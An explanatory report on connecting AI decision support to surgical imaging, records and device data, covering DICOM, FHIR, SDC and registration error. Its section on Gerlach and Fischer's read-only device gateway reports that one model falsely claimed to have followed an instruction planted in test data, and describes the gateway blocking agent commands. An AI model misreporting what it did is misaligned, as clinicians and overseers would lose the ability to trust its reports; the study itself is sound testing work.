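# Connecting AI decision support to imaging, instruments and records in surgery

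## What a digital thread in surgery is

A digital thread in surgery is a traceable chain of data that follows one patient from the first assessment through the operation to recovery. It joins the medical record, the scans, the surgical plan, the readings from devices in the operating room and the outcome. "Traceable" means that a clinician who doubts an item in the chain, such as the outline of a tumour on a planning image, can find out where and when it originated and who or what has altered it since. This history is called the item's provenance. Decision-support software, much of which now uses artificial intelligence (AI), takes data from the chain and adds to it. The software gives clinicians a prediction, warning, measurement or recommendation and leaves the decision to them.

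The term "digital thread" comes from aircraft manufacturing, and surgeons seldom use it. In surgery, it describes an aim more than a working system for most hospitals. O'Keeffe (2026), in *The digital scalpel*, observes that data from the risk assessment before an operation, the operation itself and the recovery rarely form a single stream. *B-onic Platform*, a 2026 evaluation of a planning workflow at one centre, describes many centres as relying on separate systems with limited interoperability, which is the ability of systems from different makers to exchange data and give it the same meaning.

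### From aircraft parts to patients

The U.S. Air Force's *Global Horizons* (2013), a survey of technologies that might matter to the service, defined the digital thread as "the use of digital tools and representations for design, evaluation, and life cycle management". The idea was a response to slow development. The F-35 fighter, with over 25 million lines of code, was taking nearly 200 months to develop, about three times as long as aircraft in the 1970s. The report proposed a digital stand-in for the aircraft that would serve as the authoritative source of knowledge from design to disposal. It estimated that this would probably cut development time by 25%, and recommended pilot programmes to verify that claim.

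Alia-Novobilski, in *Digital Thread laces decision-making, data for Air Force acquisition*, dates the idea of a digital thread to 2007 at the Air Force Research Laboratory and gives an example from Brench Boden, an engineer there. A factory finds a subassembly that does not conform to its design and repairs or replaces it, but nobody records why it was wrong. Years later, the same subassembly has a maintenance problem, and the crew cannot tell whether the fault came from the design, the supplier, the process or an operator. A digital thread would record the reason in the part's history, along with every later repair.

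The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, ran a project on the practical side of digital threads from 2013 to 2018. NIST (2014) describes the project's subject as reusing and tracing information throughout a product's life, particularly between engineering, manufacturing and quality control. One way to build a digital thread is to leave records in different systems and link them. Hedberg, Bajaj and Camelio (2019) did this with a graph, a network of linked data, and followed the information about one product assembly from design to manufacturing to quality inspection and back. Hospitals have a similar problem, since their scans, notes and device logs are usually in separate systems.

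The comparison with manufacturing has limits. A patient has no equivalent of the drawing that shows what an aircraft part should be. *Surgical Data Science* (Maier-Hein, Vedula and colleagues, 2017) also points out that the surgical process varies with the procedure, the patient and the surgeon, and that surgeons' changes to anatomy are frequently irreversible. A factory can scrap a bad part and consult the record afterwards, but in surgery much of a digital thread's value depends on the right information reaching the team before they cut.

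Surgical data science is very close in scope to a digital thread. Maier-Hein and colleagues define it as the field that captures, organises, analyses and models data to improve care that involves an intervention. The data may come from any point between a patient's first presentation and the long-term outcome. However, Maier-Hein and colleagues found in 2017 that electronic patient records had almost no direct integration with computer-assisted surgical systems.

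"Digital surgery" is a broader and looser term than "digital thread". Lam, Abràmoff and colleagues (2022), in *A Delphi consensus statement for digital surgery*, consulted an expert panel on the term over four rounds; 52 experts completed the first questionnaire and 38 the third. The existing definition was unclear to 71% of participants, and 86% wanted it to cover care before, around and after the operation. The final wording, which every panellist accepted, defines digital surgery as the use of technology to enhance preoperative planning, surgical performance, therapeutic support or training, so as to improve outcomes and reduce harm. A stand-alone training simulator therefore counts as digital surgery, though it is not part of any patient's digital thread. The panel also agreed that lack of interoperability between devices and systems contributes significantly to poor infrastructure for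 collecting data.

O'Keeffe divides the same subject into five layers. The bottom layer is data infrastructure (operative video, monitoring, instrument readings, health records and outcome registries). The next is connected systems, followed by computer vision, then "cognitive augmentation", which combines several streams of data into predictions, and finally human judgement at the top. The bottom two layers together form a digital thread. The scheme comes from a lecture and nobody has tested it as a whole, but it makes clear that faulty data at the bottom will affect every layer above.

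### Digital twins and integrated operating rooms

People often confuse the digital thread with the digital twin, partly because *Global Horizons* introduced them as a pair. A digital twin is a model that stays up to date with its object. The Air Force wanted one for each individual aircraft, identified by tail number, so that engineers could predict when that aircraft would need attention. The 2022 paper *Realizing the Potential of Computer-Assisted Surgery by Embedding Digital Twin Technology* proposes a surgical version. Engineers would model the patient's organs, including their physical and physiological behaviour, before the operation, and imaging and sensors would update the model as the surgeon worked. However, according to the paper, complete information is much harder to obtain during an operation than before it, and ultrasound shows anatomy far less clearly than the earlier scans.

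A digital twin of a liver would change shape when the surgeon pressed on the real liver. A digital thread could consist of just a scan, a plan, a device log and a pathology report, without any such model, as long as someone can follow the links between them. The twin needs something like a thread to supply its data.

An integrated operating room connects the equipment in one room, including cameras, displays, the operating table and monitoring devices, so that staff can see or control it from one place. The connection may end when the patient leaves, and a well-connected room can still lack the ward's blood results. Integration is incomplete even within the room. A June 2026 review, *Computer-assisted and image-guided surgery for surgical lymph-nodal staging of gynecologic cancer*, describes as a future development the "smart and hybrid operating room", with image analysis, live imaging and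 3D overlays in a single workflow.

### One patient's data, stage by stage

Mrs Brandt, an invented patient, is 66. Surgeons removed her bowel cancer two years ago, and a follow-up scan now shows a single tumour three centimetres across in the right side of her liver, close to a large vein. She takes a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat, and chemotherapy has left her liver fatty. Her surgeon proposes to cut out the tumour.

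During assessment, the clinic records the patient's diagnoses, drugs and blood results, along with the anaesthetist's examination findings. A risk model may read these from her record and calculate her probability of a serious complication. The decision to operate passes to the next stage with the risk estimate, the instruction to stop her blood thinner and perhaps a request for an intensive-care bed.

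**Planning.** A CT scan produces a stack of cross-sectional images. An AI tool can label each point in the images as liver, tumour or blood vessel, and other software turns the labels into a 3D model. The surgeon corrects the outlines, chooses where to cut and checks how much liver would remain, because a remnant that is too small can fail. If a patient's liver measures 1,400 millilitres and the plan removes 500, 900 remain, or about 64%. The 3D model, the line of the cut and the remaining volume go to the operating room. *Digital neurosurgery in the era of intelligent medicine*, a scoping review of brain surgery, calls this kind of reconstruction the informational "cornerstone" of diagnosis and planning; printed guides and navigation both start from it.

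During the operation, a navigation system aligns the scan's coordinates with Mrs Brandt's body (registration) and shows the position of a tracked instrument relative to the tumour. The liver shifts and bends once the surgeon handles it, so the team also needs fresh images, usually from ultrasound. The camera records video, and the anaesthetic monitor records blood pressure, heart rate and oxygen level. AI tools may mark anatomy on the video or warn of falling blood pressure. The ward should receive a record of the blood loss, the drugs given, the amount of liver removed and any departure from the plan. The record should include the reason for the departure, which is the information that went missing in Boden's factory.

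**Recovery.** Nurses and bedside devices add vital signs, blood results and notes. An alert model may combine them and warn that Mrs Brandt is deteriorating. Low blood pressure has a different meaning after an operation with heavy bleeding than after one with little, so the alert is more useful if the model has the operating-room data. The discharge summary and a record of any complications go to the clinic and her family doctor.

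After surgery, the pathologist reports whether the tumour reached the edge of the removed tissue, and later scans show whether it has returned. *The current status and future prospects for molecular imaging-guided precision surgery* describes a similar workflow that ends with pathology, complications and the effect on quality of life. These results can be returned to the start of the pathway to check the original risk estimate and help train the next model.

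Every one of these handovers depends on shared formats, among them DICOM for images and FHIR for health records.

### How the models work and what their accuracy figures mean

Most of the AI tools that Mrs Brandt might encounter are machine-learning models, programs whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules that someone wrote. To build the tool that outlines her tumour, developers collect scans on which specialists have already drawn the outlines. The model contains adjustable numbers, often millions of them. It computes an outline for each scan, and a training program measures how far that outline is from the specialist's and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the difference. After many thousands of repetitions, the developers test the model on scans they held back from training. External validation is a harder test, on data from patients at other hospitals.

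Anyone with access to such a model can print out all its numbers and still not learn why it put Mrs Brandt's risk at 20%. No single number stands for "fatty liver" or "close to a vein"; the result depends on all of them together. This matters because surgeons must justify a recommendation to patients and colleagues, as Alghoul, Awad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence in surgical decision-making across the perioperative continuum*. They warn that opaque or poorly calibrated models may lead to overtreatment, delay or needless avoidance of surgery.

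Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom a tool flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the tool does not flag. Suppose a ward alert covers 1,000 patients, of whom 100 develop a serious infection. If it flags 80 of those 100, its sensitivity is 80%. If it also flags 90 of the other 900, leaving 810 unflagged, its specificity is 90%. Those 90 are false alarms, so only 80 of its 170 warnings, or 47%, are correct. On a ward where 20 patients in 1,000 develop an infection, the same tool would give 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so about one warning in seven would be correct.

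A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the event occurs, so that about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have it. A model can rank patients correctly and still be poorly calibrated. If it doubled everyone's true risk, Mrs Brandt would still rank correctly between a healthier patient and a frailer one, but she would be told her risk was 40% when it was 20%, and might refuse an operation she needed.

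All these figures apply to the patients in whom they were measured. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it processes in use. O'Keeffe gives the example of AI that checks the anatomy during gallbladder removal. Almost all the evidence for it comes from planned operations on largely uninflamed gallbladders at single centres, but most bile duct injuries occur when the gallbladder is inflamed and scarred. Mrs Brandt's fatty liver poses a similar problem. Fat darkens the liver on CT and can make a tumour's edge harder to see, so a model trained mainly on healthy livers could draw the tumour's outline in the wrong place.

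### How mature the evidence is

Alghoul and colleagues mapped the research on AI in surgical decisions across the whole pathway. On 15 February 2026 they searched three databases for work published in English from 2019 to 2025, and kept 55 of the 2,900 records they found. Only eight were primary studies. The other 47 were reviews and similar syntheses, which may summarise some of the same studies.

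| Stage | Sources | Readiness for use | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 15 | Moderate | Few prospective studies; doubts about explanation and about transfer to other hospitals |
| During surgery | 4 | Low | Disrupted workflow; need for instant results; clinicians' trust; few prospective studies |
| After surgery | 5 | Low to moderate | Poor fit with follow-up care; differing outcome measures; few prospective studies |
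| Several stages or general | 31 | No separate rating | |

The readiness ratings are relative judgements, not numerical scores, and "moderate" does not mean ready for routine use. Tools used before surgery are rated higher because some have larger datasets and stronger validation, and because they do not have to work in real time. For tools that analyse surgical video, the reviewers found that limited access to well-labelled recordings was often a greater obstacle than computing power. Of the eight primary studies, two reported external validation and four contributed prospective evidence, which is collected by following patients over time instead of using old records.

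Even this review is only a rough guide. The reviewers registered no protocol, and they discarded 2,124 records in a "relevance refinement" before formal screening. Judging by their titles, one of the eight primary studies is about radiotherapy, another is about a catheter treatment for heart rhythm problems, and none is about the liver.

Alghoul and colleagues include no primary study of a whole connected pathway, so none compares patients whose tools shared data from assessment to follow-up with patients whose tools worked separately. Each of the eight primary studies covers a single tool or task, such as predicting the spread of breast cancer to the lymph nodes from MRI, supporting decisions during stomach endoscopy, or predicting the outcome of surgery for a compressed spinal cord. The 31 sources that span several stages are mostly reviews, which discuss many tools without testing them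 together. The neurosurgical review describes its six technologies as a connected system, but it too draws on separate publications. *B-onic Platform* comes closer because it evaluates a connected workflow in actual use, though only at one centre and for planning and checking plans. A trial of a full pathway may exist outside the review's search terms.

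## How records, scans and devices exchange data

Hospital systems use different standards to exchange a patient's CT scan, blood results and heart rate during an operation. DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine) is both a file format for scans and a set of rules for sending them. Record systems can share their contents through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard from the organisation Health Level Seven (HL7). SDC (Service-oriented Device Connectivity), a newer family of standards within IEEE 11073, covers live readings from equipment around the bed or operating table. An AI tool that combines a scan, a record and live readings therefore needs three kinds of connection, or a gateway program that translates between them.

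Two systems can exchange data without interpreting it the same way. In a 2021 review, Maier-Hein and colleagues describe several levels of interoperability, three of which matter most here. At the technical level, a signal gets from one machine to another. An HDMI cable between an endoscope's camera and a wall screen does this, but a program receiving the signal would get only a picture, with no patient identifier it could read. At the syntactic level, both systems use the same format, so a program can find the field that holds the patient's name. At the semantic level, both systems also interpret the contents the same way, for example by treating a certain code as heart rate.

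### Scans: DICOM

A CT scan of the liver can consist of several hundred images, each stored as a DICOM file. Each file contains the image's pixels and a list of labelled entries, including the patient's name and hospital number, the time of the scan, the distance between neighbouring pixels, and the position and angle of the slice. Other entries group the images into series and the series into one examination. The scanner sends the files to the hospital's image archive, and viewers, planning software and AI tools fetch them from there.

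Measurements depend on these entries as much as on the pixels. If Mrs Brandt's tumour is 40 pixels wide and the entry for pixel spacing is 0.75 millimetres, the tumour is 30 millimetres across. A tool that ignored the entry and assumed a spacing of one millimetre would give a width of 40 millimetres. If it made the same mistake in all three directions, its estimate of the tumour's volume would be about 2.4 times the true volume.

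A tool that outlines the tumour can save its result in DICOM too, as a separate object that identifies the images the outline was based on. If the tool exports only a screenshot, the surgeon can look at the outline, but planning software cannot measure it or build a 3D model from it.

Maier-Hein and colleagues call DICOM the undisputed standard for managing medical images. By contrast, they write, hospital staff often discuss other documents as printouts or PDF files and then scan the resulting decision into the record, and the plan for a complex operation may exist only in handwriting.

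Video is harder to handle because of its size. Uncompressed high-definition video at 60 frames a second needs 2.98 gigabits per second, about three times the capacity of a typical network port, and the recording of one operation can exceed 50 gigabytes. A 2019 extension, DICOM Real-Time Video, sends live video and synchronised data over a network at a quality comparable to a standard operating-room video cable. Compression makes the video smaller, but Maier-Hein and colleagues warn that a loss of detail too small for a person to notice can still impair an algorithm.

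### Records: FHIR

FHIR divides a record into small units called resources, such as a patient, a prescription, a procedure or an observation. Each resource has an address on a server, and a program requests it much as a browser requests a web page. A sample observation from HL7 has a status ("final"), a category (vital signs), codes for oxygen saturation, a link to the patient, a time and a value of 95%. If a risk model needs all of a patient's haemoglobin results since January, the server can return them as a set of observations.

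Most of the codes used in FHIR come from outside vocabularies. LOINC covers laboratory tests and measurements, and SNOMED CT covers clinical terms in general. Maier-Hein and colleagues report that FHIR itself defines fewer than 200 concepts, while SNOMED CT contains more than 340,000. A shared vocabulary does not fill in missing data. If one hospital records blood loss after liver surgery and another does not, that field will be empty in the second hospital's records, even though its meaning is well defined.

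FHIR lets a tool fetch data but does not determine when the tool runs or where the clinician sees its output. Two other HL7 standards, SMART on FHIR and CDS (clinical decision support) Hooks, cover that.

SMART on FHIR lets a clinician open an app from inside the record. When Mrs Brandt's surgeon starts a risk calculator this way, the record system gives the app the identity of the patient whose chart is open and limited permission, for example to read laboratory results but not to change prescriptions. The surgeon does not have to search for Mrs Brandt again, which removes one chance of choosing the wrong patient.

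With CDS Hooks, the record system automatically contacts the tool when a particular event occurs, such as a doctor opening a chart or signing an order, and sends the data the tool needs. The tool replies with "cards", short messages that may include a suggestion or a link to a SMART app. If the surgeon signed an order to restart Mrs Brandt's blood thinner, a card might show that her haemoglobin had fallen since the morning. The surgeon could act on the card or dismiss it. This approach suits decisions made at a definite moment, but not a tool that has to follow blood pressure from second to second, because nobody is clicking in the record to trigger it.

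### Live readings: SDC

A FHIR server returns data that a person or machine has already filed. During an operation, a tool may need the monitor's current reading, and SDC is designed to supply it. In SDC, a device that offers data acts as a "provider" and a program or device that uses the data acts as a "consumer", though one machine can be both.

HL7 and IHE's *Service-oriented Device Point-of-care Interoperability (SDPi)* (2026) describes how a system that uses data (a consumer) connects to one that supplies it (a provider). The provider announces itself on the network, or the consumer searches for providers. The consumer then requests a list of the provider's services and subscribes to the ones it needs. After that, the provider sends a report whenever something changes and can also stream waveforms such as an ECG. Some hospital networks do not allow the broadcasts this search needs, so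 a central register of devices can be used instead.

Each provider keeps its data in two parts, descriptions and states. Descriptions define what the device can report, such as a heart rate in beats per minute. States hold the current data, such as a heart rate of 96. Descriptions seldom change, so the device can send the short states repeatedly without resending the descriptions, which saves network capacity. IEEE (2017) defines this structure in standard 11073-10207.

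The descriptions form a hierarchy. HL7's *Point-of-Care Device Implementation Guide*, a draft on how to represent device data in FHIR, puts the whole device at the top, followed by its modules, their channels and the individual measurements. A heart rate might belong to one lead of the ECG module of a particular monitor. A consumer can follow the hierarchy to find the sensor that produced a number, which matters when an ECG and a finger probe are both measuring the same patient's heart rate. SDC can also carry commands, such as to take a blood-pressure reading or change the rate of an infusion pump.

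SDC leaves manufacturers many choices, and SDPi narrows them. HL7 and Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE) publish SDPi. IHE is a non-profit organisation that selects existing standards for particular clinical tasks and runs events where manufacturers test their products with one another's. Version 2.4.1 of SDPi, from May 2026, has four "profiles", or sets of detailed requirements. The plug-and-trust profile covers how participants discover one another and connect securely, and requires them all to synchronise their clocks. The reporting and alerting profiles add safety requirements for devices that exchange measurements and alarms. The external control profile covers commands. SDPi also specifies gateways to FHIR and to HL7 Version 2, the older message format that many hospital systems use.

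This version lacks several features that AI developers would want. HL7 and IHE will not add even basic external control before version 3.0, and they expect the underlying safety standard in 2027. They have also postponed the "smart app platform", which would let a program use a few readings without implementing all of SDC. Detailed content rules exist for patient monitors, ventilators, infusion pumps and surgical devices, but not yet for anaesthesia devices. The entire document has trial status, so manufacturers can build to it while HL7 and IHE continue to revise it.

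### One heart-rate reading

At 10:42, Mrs Brandt's monitor calculates a heart rate of 96 beats per minute from her ECG. An alert tool elsewhere in the hospital uses heart rate to look for early signs of bleeding. The monitor updates its heart-rate state, and a FHIR gateway that subscribes to the monitor receives the new value. The gateway looks up the value's description, builds an observation and sends it to a server. The tool fetches the observation and enters 96 into its calculation, but it can still go wrong even if every message arrives intact.

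Someone must first link the monitor to the patient. If staff forgot to clear the previous patient from the monitor, the gateway will file the new patient's heart rate in the previous patient's record, even though the data is correctly formatted. HL7 leaves managing the links between patients and devices to future versions of its device guide.

The monitor's clock must also be right. If it is six minutes slow, the observation will have the time 10:36, and a tool that compares it with other events may place the rise in her heart rate before the surgeon cut a vessel when it came afterwards. If the clock is corrected with a sudden jump, times recorded before the jump do not line up with those recorded after it, so SDPi gives each stretch of consistent time its own identifier. People can also misread dates. HL7's sample observation displays its date as 05/12/2014, which is 5 December to a British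 reader and 12 May to an American. The underlying FHIR data avoids the ambiguity by putting the year first, then the month and the day.

Codes also need translating. HL7 gives 147842 as the IEEE code for heart rate from an ECG, but FHIR's rules for vital signs require a LOINC code, so a device that sends only IEEE codes needs a translation step. HL7's *Vital Signs Profile*, an early draft for bedside devices, noted this difficulty. In Britain, NHS Digital's *FHIR Vital Signs profiles API standards* requires systems to include a SNOMED CT code, even if they also include a LOINC code.

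| Vocabulary | Code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 11073 | 147842 | Heart rate from an ECG |
| IEEE 11073 | 150456 | Oxygen saturation from a pulse oximeter (finger probe) |
| LOINC | 8867-4 | Heart rate |
| SNOMED CT | 364075005 | Heart rate |

The translation can lose detail. HL7 acknowledges that the device's own code may be more specific than the LOINC code, and here only the IEEE code shows that the heart rate came from an ECG. That could matter for Mrs Brandt, who has an irregular heartbeat. Some of her heartbeats may be too weak to produce a pulse at the finger, so a finger probe could count fewer beats than the ECG. If the gateway discards the IEEE code, the tool may treat the two rates as the same measurement.

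Missing or misread units cause similar trouble. Without a unit, 96 could be a heart rate or an oxygen saturation in percent, and both are plausible for a patient under anaesthetic. A blood pressure of 16 kilopascals is the same as one of 120 millimetres of mercury, but a tool that processed the 16 as millimetres would register a life-threatening emergency. HL7's device guide therefore requires a standard code for each number's unit wherever such a code exists.

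Finally, the value must be valid and recent. Gerlach and Fischer (2026), in *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents*, distinguish between readable and usable data. One of their test cases contains a heart rate of 74 with a familiar code, labelled stale (out of date), and an oxygen saturation of 98, labelled invalid. A program can read and name both numbers, but it should not treat either as the patient's current condition. The labels must also be trustworthy. If an electrode slips and the monitor does not detect it, the reading will arrive on time and without a warning. Gerlach and Fischer point out that a correct format and a recent timestamp cannot establish that the sensor is accurate, the clock is synchronised or the patient is the right one.

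### Language models that read devices

Gerlach and Fischer wanted to know whether AI agents could read data from SDC devices without being able to operate them. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to read and which tools to use. Many agents obtain their data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between AI applications and outside systems. A gateway between SDC and MCP converts the measurements, alarms and device descriptions into pages that an agent can read. It uses a mapping file, which people wrote in advance, to add plain names, units and the source of each item.

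An agent can also propose a change, such as setting a ventilator's oxygen level to 45%. The gateway checks that the ventilator exists, that its data is recent and that 45% is within the permitted range of 21% to 100%. It then accepts or rejects the proposal as a "dry run" and sends nothing to the ventilator. A further step can record an approval, but the gateway still does not carry out the change. This protection holds whatever the language model outputs, because the gateway gives it no access to the device's controls.

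The researchers tested five language models on a simulated patient monitor and a simulated ventilator. They wrote five scenarios: several alarms at once, two devices of the same type, a measurement with an unknown code, a device that had dropped off the network, and stale or invalid readings. These gave 28 combinations of task and scenario. Each model attempted every combination three times, for 420 cases in all.

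In one scenario, the monitor reported a heart rate of 148, above the alarm limit of 125, while the ventilator reported high airway pressure. The gateway looked up the heart rate's code, attached the name "heart_rate" and linked the alarm to the measurement that triggered it. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, then listed both alarms, each with the correct device and priority.

The models passed 414 of the 420 cases overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B passed all 84 of theirs, while GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS 20B passed 81 each. In all six failures, the answer contradicted itself. GPT-OSS wrote in all three attempts that no alarm was active but set the machine-readable alarm field to "true". A program that used only that field would have received a false alarm, although a clinician who read the sentence would have been correctly informed. In its three failures, GPT-4.1 mini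 did not follow an instruction that the researchers had planted in the data but reported that it had.

An ordinary program with fixed rules passed all 28 combinations, so these scores do not show that the task needed a language model. Gerlach and Fischer do not argue that agents should replace such programs for simple questions about alarms. An agent's possible advantage is that it could answer questions nobody had programmed in advance, but the study did not test whether that would help anyone in a hospital.

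A second experiment examined how much the presentation of the data mattered. GPT-4.1 mini passed 63 of 84 cases with raw device data, 75 with generic MCP pages and 81 with the gateway's enriched pages. With raw data, the model had no catalogue of pages to choose from and invented 15 addresses. The six cases that enrichment corrected were two tasks, each repeated three times. The model had already found the right alarms in all six with the generic pages, but had called the measurement "High Heart Rate" or "heart rate" where the marking scheme accepted only "heart_rate". The enriched pages therefore helped the model to produce answers that other software could use, but the results do not show that they improved its recognition of alarms. They also contained about 45% more text than the generic pages.

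The study's clearest demonstration that a connection is not enough came from a separate test, which connected the researchers' gateway to an independent program that simulates an SDC device. The program has its own codebase, written in a different programming language. All five attempts to copy the device's state succeeded, as did all 40 attempts to read the resulting pages. However, the gateway recognised none of the device's 11 measurement codes. It safely labelled them as unknown instead of guessing, but an AI tool would have received 11 numbers with no way to tell what they measured. In tests with the researchers' own simulated devices, the gateway recognised seven of 11 codes.

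A mapping file can also contain a wrong label. Gerlach and Fischer's printed sample assigns the code 150456 to heart rate, but in the IEEE vocabulary that code means oxygen saturation from a pulse oximeter. The sample does not name a vocabulary, so the number may be only a placeholder for the simulation. With a real monitor that used IEEE codes, the same entry would label an oxygen saturation of 96% as heart rate. The gateway's unit check should catch this error, since oxygen saturation is in percent and heart rate is in beats per minute, but it could not catch a mix-up between two quantities with the same unit. Gerlach and Fischer note that their automatic checks cannot establish whether a label is medically correct.

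The restriction on operating devices held in every test. A counter recorded no attempts to send a command, and the gateway rejected proposals that relied on stale, invalid or missing data. It also rejected a proposal when the device's state had changed since the agent submitted it. These were finite software tests on the researchers' own computers, with no hospital equipment, clinical network, patients or clinicians. The approval step did not verify who was approving. An agent could also still mislead a clinician with a wrong summary, because the gateway blocks commands but doesn't filter out incorrect text. The researchers propose read-only tests on real SDC networks next, followed by a study of how clinicians would use the approval step.

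### Integration projects and adoption by 2026

Connected operating rooms have been a goal for more than two decades. In 2004, around 100 experts met to plan the operating room of 2020 and asked for common standards, interoperable equipment and better access to records during surgery. A 2021 review by Maier-Hein and colleagues found many of the same problems still unsolved.

SDC grew out of OR.NET, a German research ministry project that developed ways to connect devices from different manufacturers and later became a non-profit association. Another German project, OP 4.1, used SDC as the basis of a platform on which hospitals could install apps, as on a smartphone. The CONDOR project in Strasbourg aimed to develop a new video standard and a "surgical control tower" that would analyse recordings and live images from operating rooms. According to Maier-Hein and colleagues, commercial integrated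 operating rooms often only connected cameras to screens, and some equipment, including certain anaesthesia systems, could not join a network at all.

Since then, SDC has gained official standing. ZEISS's *Interoperability in Healthcare* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added SDC to its recognised standards at the end of 2024, which lets manufacturers refer to it when they apply for device clearance. In 2025, Europe adopted ISO/IEEE 11073-10700, the base safety requirements for SDC products, and ISO/IEEE 11073-10701, those for exchanging measurements. GE HealthCare joined the OR.NET association in April 2025 to help complete and spread the standard, which it still described as "emerging" (GE HealthCare, 2025).

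SDC is not yet widely installed. Philips' *Defining a practical path to device interoperability* (2026) states that widespread adoption "will take time", because hospitals own a mixture of old and new devices and replace them slowly. Philips is still developing its own SDC functions. Meanwhile, it sells systems that rely on drivers, which are software that translates the language of a particular device. The company has a commercial reason to recommend these systems, but others describe hospitals similarly. ZEISS's *Discover New Opportunities for Point-of-Care* calls integration between devices "almost non-existent", especially across manufacturers, and HL7 and IHE write that devices currently use private protocols to communicate with a server from their own manufacturer. Philips does not say how many hospitals use SDC, and recognition by a regulator or membership of an association is not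 evidence of routine use.

The link between SDC and FHIR is also unfinished. HL7's *Mapping from IEEE 11073-10207 SDC to FHIR* belongs to a draft that is still being balloted, and the page has "informative" status, so manufacturers do not have to follow it. A developer who wants Mrs Brandt's heart rate in 2026 will therefore probably need to get it from the manufacturer's server or from the patient record. HL7 and IHE warn that going through these extra servers limits performance and data quality.

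## From scan to surgical navigation

DICOM can deliver Mrs Brandt's scan to the operating room intact, but the scan's coordinates describe her position in the scanner days or weeks earlier. Before a navigation system can guide her surgeon, software has to work out where each point in the scan now lies on the operating table. The process from scan to navigation has seven steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who can correct it |
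|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | The patient, usually with contrast dye in her blood vessels | A stack of images | The radiographer, by repeating the scan |
| AI outlining | The images | A label for each point: liver, tumour, vessel or other tissue | A radiologist, engineer or surgeon, by redrawing the outline |
| 3D model | The labels | Surfaces of the liver, tumour and vessels | An engineer or surgeon, by comparing the model with the images |
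| Plan | The model, the images and the patient's condition | The line of the cut and the healthy tissue to remove around the tumour | The surgeon, before and during the operation |
| Registration | Matching points in the scan and on the patient | The rotation and shift that align the scan with the patient | The surgeon or a technician, by repeating it |
| Tracking | Signals from cameras or magnetic sensors | The position and angle of the instrument | The operating-room team, by clearing the view or checking the instrument's tip |
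| Display | The model, plan and instrument position | A picture on a screen or over the live video | The surgeon, by checking it against visible anatomy or switching it off |

### Outlining and planning

The quality of the scan limits every later step. *Errors according to the number of registered markers used in navigation-assisted surgery* lists slice thickness and voxel size (a voxel is a 3D pixel) among the settings that can introduce error. If Mrs Brandt's slices are 5 millimetres apart, the top of her tumour could lie anywhere between two of them.

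AI outlining (segmentation) can mistakenly join the tumour to the vein beside it or miss a thin vessel. At the Madrid hospital in the *B-onic Platform* study, biomedical engineers correct the software's outlines under a surgeon's supervision.

Tools that outline anatomy on scans may be less accurate in other settings than published figures suggest. Acerra, Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Implant Dentistry*, reviewed tools that outline structures such as the nerve canal of the lower jaw, and found that reported scores often exceeded 90%. However, many studies used old scans from a single institution. The tools were usually scored against outlines drawn by experts, who may disagree about subtle findings. Scan settings such as voxel size may also affect a model's results.

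The Dice coefficient is a common score for comparing two outlines. It is twice the volume they share divided by the sum of their volumes, so identical outlines score 1. An error of a given width lowers the score more for a small structure than for a large one. If software draws Mrs Brandt's 30-millimetre tumour 1 millimetre too small all the way round, the score is about 0.90, treating the tumour as a sphere. The same error around her whole liver gives about 0.98. A high score for the liver is therefore weak evidence that the tumour's edge is accurate, and neither score shows whether the error is next to the vein.

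The software that builds the 3D model usually smooths the steps between slices, which can erase a thin vessel or a small bulge on the tumour. The finished model looks equally solid where the scan was clear and where the edge was uncertain, so the surgeon needs to compare it with the original images.

The surgeon's plan can be wrong because the model is wrong, because the tumour has grown since the scan, or because staff in the operating room have opened an old version. The B-onic software keeps successive versions of each design and logs when the surgical team approves the final plan. Surgeons carry out many of its plans without navigation, using a guide printed by the hospital that fits against the bone and directs the cut.

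Patients at the Madrid hospital did better after it introduced the platform. Planning took 34% less time for the 308 plans from 2020 to 2024 than for patients from 2018 and 2019. Average operating time fell from 226 to 181 minutes, and complications within 30 days fell from 12.9% to 10.7%. The platform may not have caused all of these improvements, since other aspects of care could have changed over those years. The researchers also left out cases in which the surgeon did not use the printed model or guide, which may have removed some of the plans that failed.

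### Registration and its error formula

Registration commonly relies on matching points, called fiducials. In skull surgery, these can be small markers that the surgeon attaches before the scan. In liver surgery, they are more often natural landmarks, such as places where a blood vessel divides. Someone identifies each point in the scan and then locates it on the patient with a tracked pointer or ultrasound probe.

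*Introduction to Fiducial Registration for Medical Applications* (Fitzpatrick, 2015) sets out the calculation in six lines of code. The program subtracts the centre of each set of points from that set, so that both are centred on the same spot. It then finds the rotation that minimises the average squared distance between matching points, and finally the shift that moves one centre onto the other. The program must also rule out mirror images, because if the markers lie almost in a plane, a reflection can fit them slightly better than the true rotation but would put the target on the wrong side of that plane.

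This is a rigid registration: it can turn and move the scan but cannot bend it. Three kinds of error describe how well it works:

- Fiducial localisation error (FLE) is the distance between a marker's recorded position and its true position. It arises when, for example, a surgeon picks a point slightly to one side of where a vessel divides.
- Fiducial registration error (FRE) is the distance that remains between matching markers after the program has aligned them. It is also known as the residual.
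- Target registration error (TRE) is the misalignment at a point that the program did not use for the alignment, such as the tumour.

Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer (1998), in *Derivation of expected registration error for point-based rigid-body registration*, worked out how to predict the target error from the localisation error. The standard approximation is:

TRE² ≈ (FLE²/N)(1 + (1/3) Σ d²/f²)

TRE and FLE are root-mean-square values, a kind of average over many registrations that gives extra weight to large errors. N is the number of markers. The sum, Σ, has one term for each of the three principal axes of the marker arrangement. These axes are perpendicular lines through the centre of the markers, and their directions follow how the markers are spread out. For each axis, d is the distance from the axis to the target, and f is the root-mean-square distance from the axis to the markers.

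In the formula, FLE²/N shrinks as N grows because errors at individual markers partly cancel out when the program averages them. The marker errors also tilt the scan slightly, and a tilt displaces distant points more than near ones, so the target error grows with d. Markers that lie almost in a line are a poor choice because f is tiny for the axis along that line, so they barely constrain the scan's rotation around it. Surgeons can reduce the error by using more markers, spreading them widely and centring them on the target.

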